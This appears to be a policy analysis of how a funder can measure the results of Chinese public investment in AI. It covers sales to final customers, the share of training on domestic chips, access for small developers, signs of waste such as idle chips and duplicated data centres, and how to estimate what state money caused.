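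A funder should count only sales to final customers, and check where those customers are. Other sales, such as the cloud computing that laboratories rent with their investors' money, inflate the total. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese users pay for video generation but very little for text and general assistants, and that growth now comes from foreign demand. Dependence on foreign customers makes revenue vulnerable to politics. The House committees took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor on why US companies adopt Chinese models, and want the US government to support an American alternative.

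A ministry that wants independence from US suppliers may accept losses for years, but it still needs to know how large they are. Graylin and colleagues argue that DeepSeek has no conventional business model and relies on the expectation that the state will support it, so its high valuation cannot replace sales as a measure of commercial success.

### Training on domestic chips

This section uses the share of all training compute that Chinese chips provide. Counting chips would give a much higher figure. If a laboratory trains on equal numbers of H800s and the Ascend chips that Huawei tested in 2025, half its chips are Chinese, but they process only about 14 percent of the text.

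Developers rarely publish enough to calculate the share of training done on Chinese chips. For the most advanced models it is probably below half, because much of their training still takes place on Nvidia chips abroad. Sales figures are a poor substitute. MERICS reports that Nvidia sold more than a million H20s in China in 2024 and Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips, but many of those chips run models for users and are not used for training.

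A developer can pretrain a model on Nvidia chips abroad, do the last stage of fine-tuning on Ascend chips at home, and advertise the model as trained on domestic hardware. The funder should therefore not rely on announcements alone, and should ask for the chip-hours used at each stage of training and where they were used.

The domestic share can also rise because foreign chips do less training. Suppose foreign chips do 90 units of training and Chinese chips do 10. If the US remote-access rule cuts the foreign amount to 30, the domestic share rises from 10 to 25 percent, even though Chinese chips do no more training than before and total training falls by 60 percent. A higher share is therefore a sign of success only if the amount of training done on Chinese chips has also grown.

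### Access for smaller developers

A funder could define a standard job, such as 10,000 chip-hours of fine-tuning, and record how much a small company pays for it and how long it waits. The national scheduling platform publishes registrations, which show neither the price nor the wait. Officials would probably learn more by asking ten small teams in different cities to request the same job, which would cost little.

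There is better evidence on using models than on training them. Mozilla finds that the best open model trails the best closed model by three points on a general index and costs about 60 percent as much. Prices per token can mislead, because some models need more tokens to finish a task. CAISI compared the cost of tasks that both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini had solved. Across seven benchmarks, V4-Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

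A small company can build products with cheap models, but it still needs chips to train its own. It also can't easily reproduce an open model, since none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined came with its full data recipe.

The number of developers is another possible measure, but it is hard to interpret. More than 100 models were on show at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2025 and far fewer a year later, according to Graylin and colleagues. Some teams may have stopped because they couldn't get chips, and others because DeepSeek released a better model for free. Public money might help in the first case, but in the second it would support a model that nobody needs. A short survey of teams that have stopped training could distinguish these cases.

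### Early signs of waste

Waste usually becomes visible in invoices and meter readings long before it reaches national statistics.

Subsidy chasing appears first in a company's income, when grants and vouchers grow faster than sales to unrelated customers. Another sign is that the company opens an office in each city that offers a new scheme. A voucher programme can test for subsidy chasing by lowering the subsidy in steps, say from 50 percent to 30 and then 10. If most customers leave at the first step, their demand depended on the subsidy. Local officials have little reason to check. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge these officials on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation output and social stability, and opening a new project helps with most of these.

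Planning applications can reveal duplicated projects. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a national scramble in which towns and counties win data centres from some major cities, amid worries about overbuilding. Wang reports that companies and local governments proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. If five counties each name the same cloud company as the main tenant for a 100-megawatt centre, a provincial official can ask the company how much it plans to rent in total. If the company says 150 megawatts, at least three of the five centres lack the main tenant they named.

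Uninstalled chips are easy to detect with an electricity meter. A centre running 10,000 chips should draw about 10 megawatts, at one kilowatt each. If it draws only 2 megawatts, most of the chips are idle or still in boxes. A server that sits in storage for 18 months while the grid company builds a substation loses more than a third of a four-year working life. Funders can easily avoid this by releasing money for chips only once the site has power.

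Late payment is a weaker signal. According to Sean's article on GDS, the company will build about 12 billion yuan of data centres in 2026 but pay only 8.5 billion during the year, so its suppliers will have to wait for the rest. This may be normal in construction, but it would be worrying if the delay lengthened while the data centres filled more slowly.

Unused models are harder to spot because a release produces headlines, rankings and downloads in the first week. The test is whether anyone is building on the model six months later. MERICS ran a similar test on MindSpore, Huawei's software for training models, by searching the Chinese code-sharing site Gitee. The search returned 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 for each of two American-made rivals, although Huawei had moved MindSpore's development to Gitee. A funder could run the same kind of search for any model it paid for,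 and ask the developer how many tokens paying customers use each month.

### How much of the success public money caused

Even if every test showed that China has models close to the frontier, the state might have had little to do with it. The National AI Industry Investment Fund first bought into DeepSeek in 2026, more than a year after V3 and R1 came out, so its money cannot have produced either model. The state's role is harder to judge for Zhipu, because its models grew out of earlier research at public institutions.

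MERICS credits the rapid progress of Chinese model developers to ample private funding and access to open-source work from abroad. The state also helped by paying for the universities that trained many of the engineers and by keeping out Western competitors, neither of which appears as investment in laboratories.

The House committees argue that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing let Chinese developers sustain heavy losses and undercut American prices. Even if this is true of 2026, it may explain very little about how DeepSeek learned to train models cheaply. The committees also have a political interest in finding state support behind a commercial rival, just as Chinese officials have an interest in claiming credit for its success.

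The effects of public and private money are hard to separate because private investors follow the state. Wang describes them shifting their portfolios towards a sector, and founders moving into it, when Beijing names it a priority. If a state fund's 1 billion yuan attracts 5 billion from investors who would otherwise have stayed away, the fund helped bring about all 6 billion of investment, but it added nothing if they would have invested the full 6 billion anyway. To judge what the state added to DeepSeek's second round, we would need to know whether other investors had offered to take the state's 27 percent on the same terms.

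Wang thinks waste and success come from the same system, and points to electric cars. About 500 ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019 and roughly 400 later closed, but by 2025 BYD was selling more battery-electric cars than Tesla. She sees the same pattern in the falling price of AI. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who treats every bankruptcy as proof of failure, but it can't show that BYD's success required so many failures. The AI price war also doesn't fully fit her account, because DeepSeek started the 2024 price cuts and had no state shareholders at the time.

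A funder can measure its effect on smaller companies fairly cheaply. Suppose a city holds a lottery among 200 good applicants for 100 vouchers worth 1 million yuan each. Two years later, 30 of the winners and 20 of the others have a product with paying customers. The best estimate is that the vouchers caused 10 of the winners' successes, at a cost of 10 million yuan each, rather than the 3.3 million the city would get by counting all 30. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the city would need about 300 companies in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably. Several cities with similar schemes could pool their results.

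When officials score applications, they can compare companies just above the cut-off with those just below it, since the two groups should be nearly alike. This comparison doesn't work for frontier laboratories, because there are too few of them. For these laboratories, the funder has to rely on dated records of who paid for which chips, what the laboratory had planned before the money arrived, and what private investors had offered. Someone has to collect those records at the time of the investment, because after a success both the founder and the official who approved the grant will remember the plan differently.
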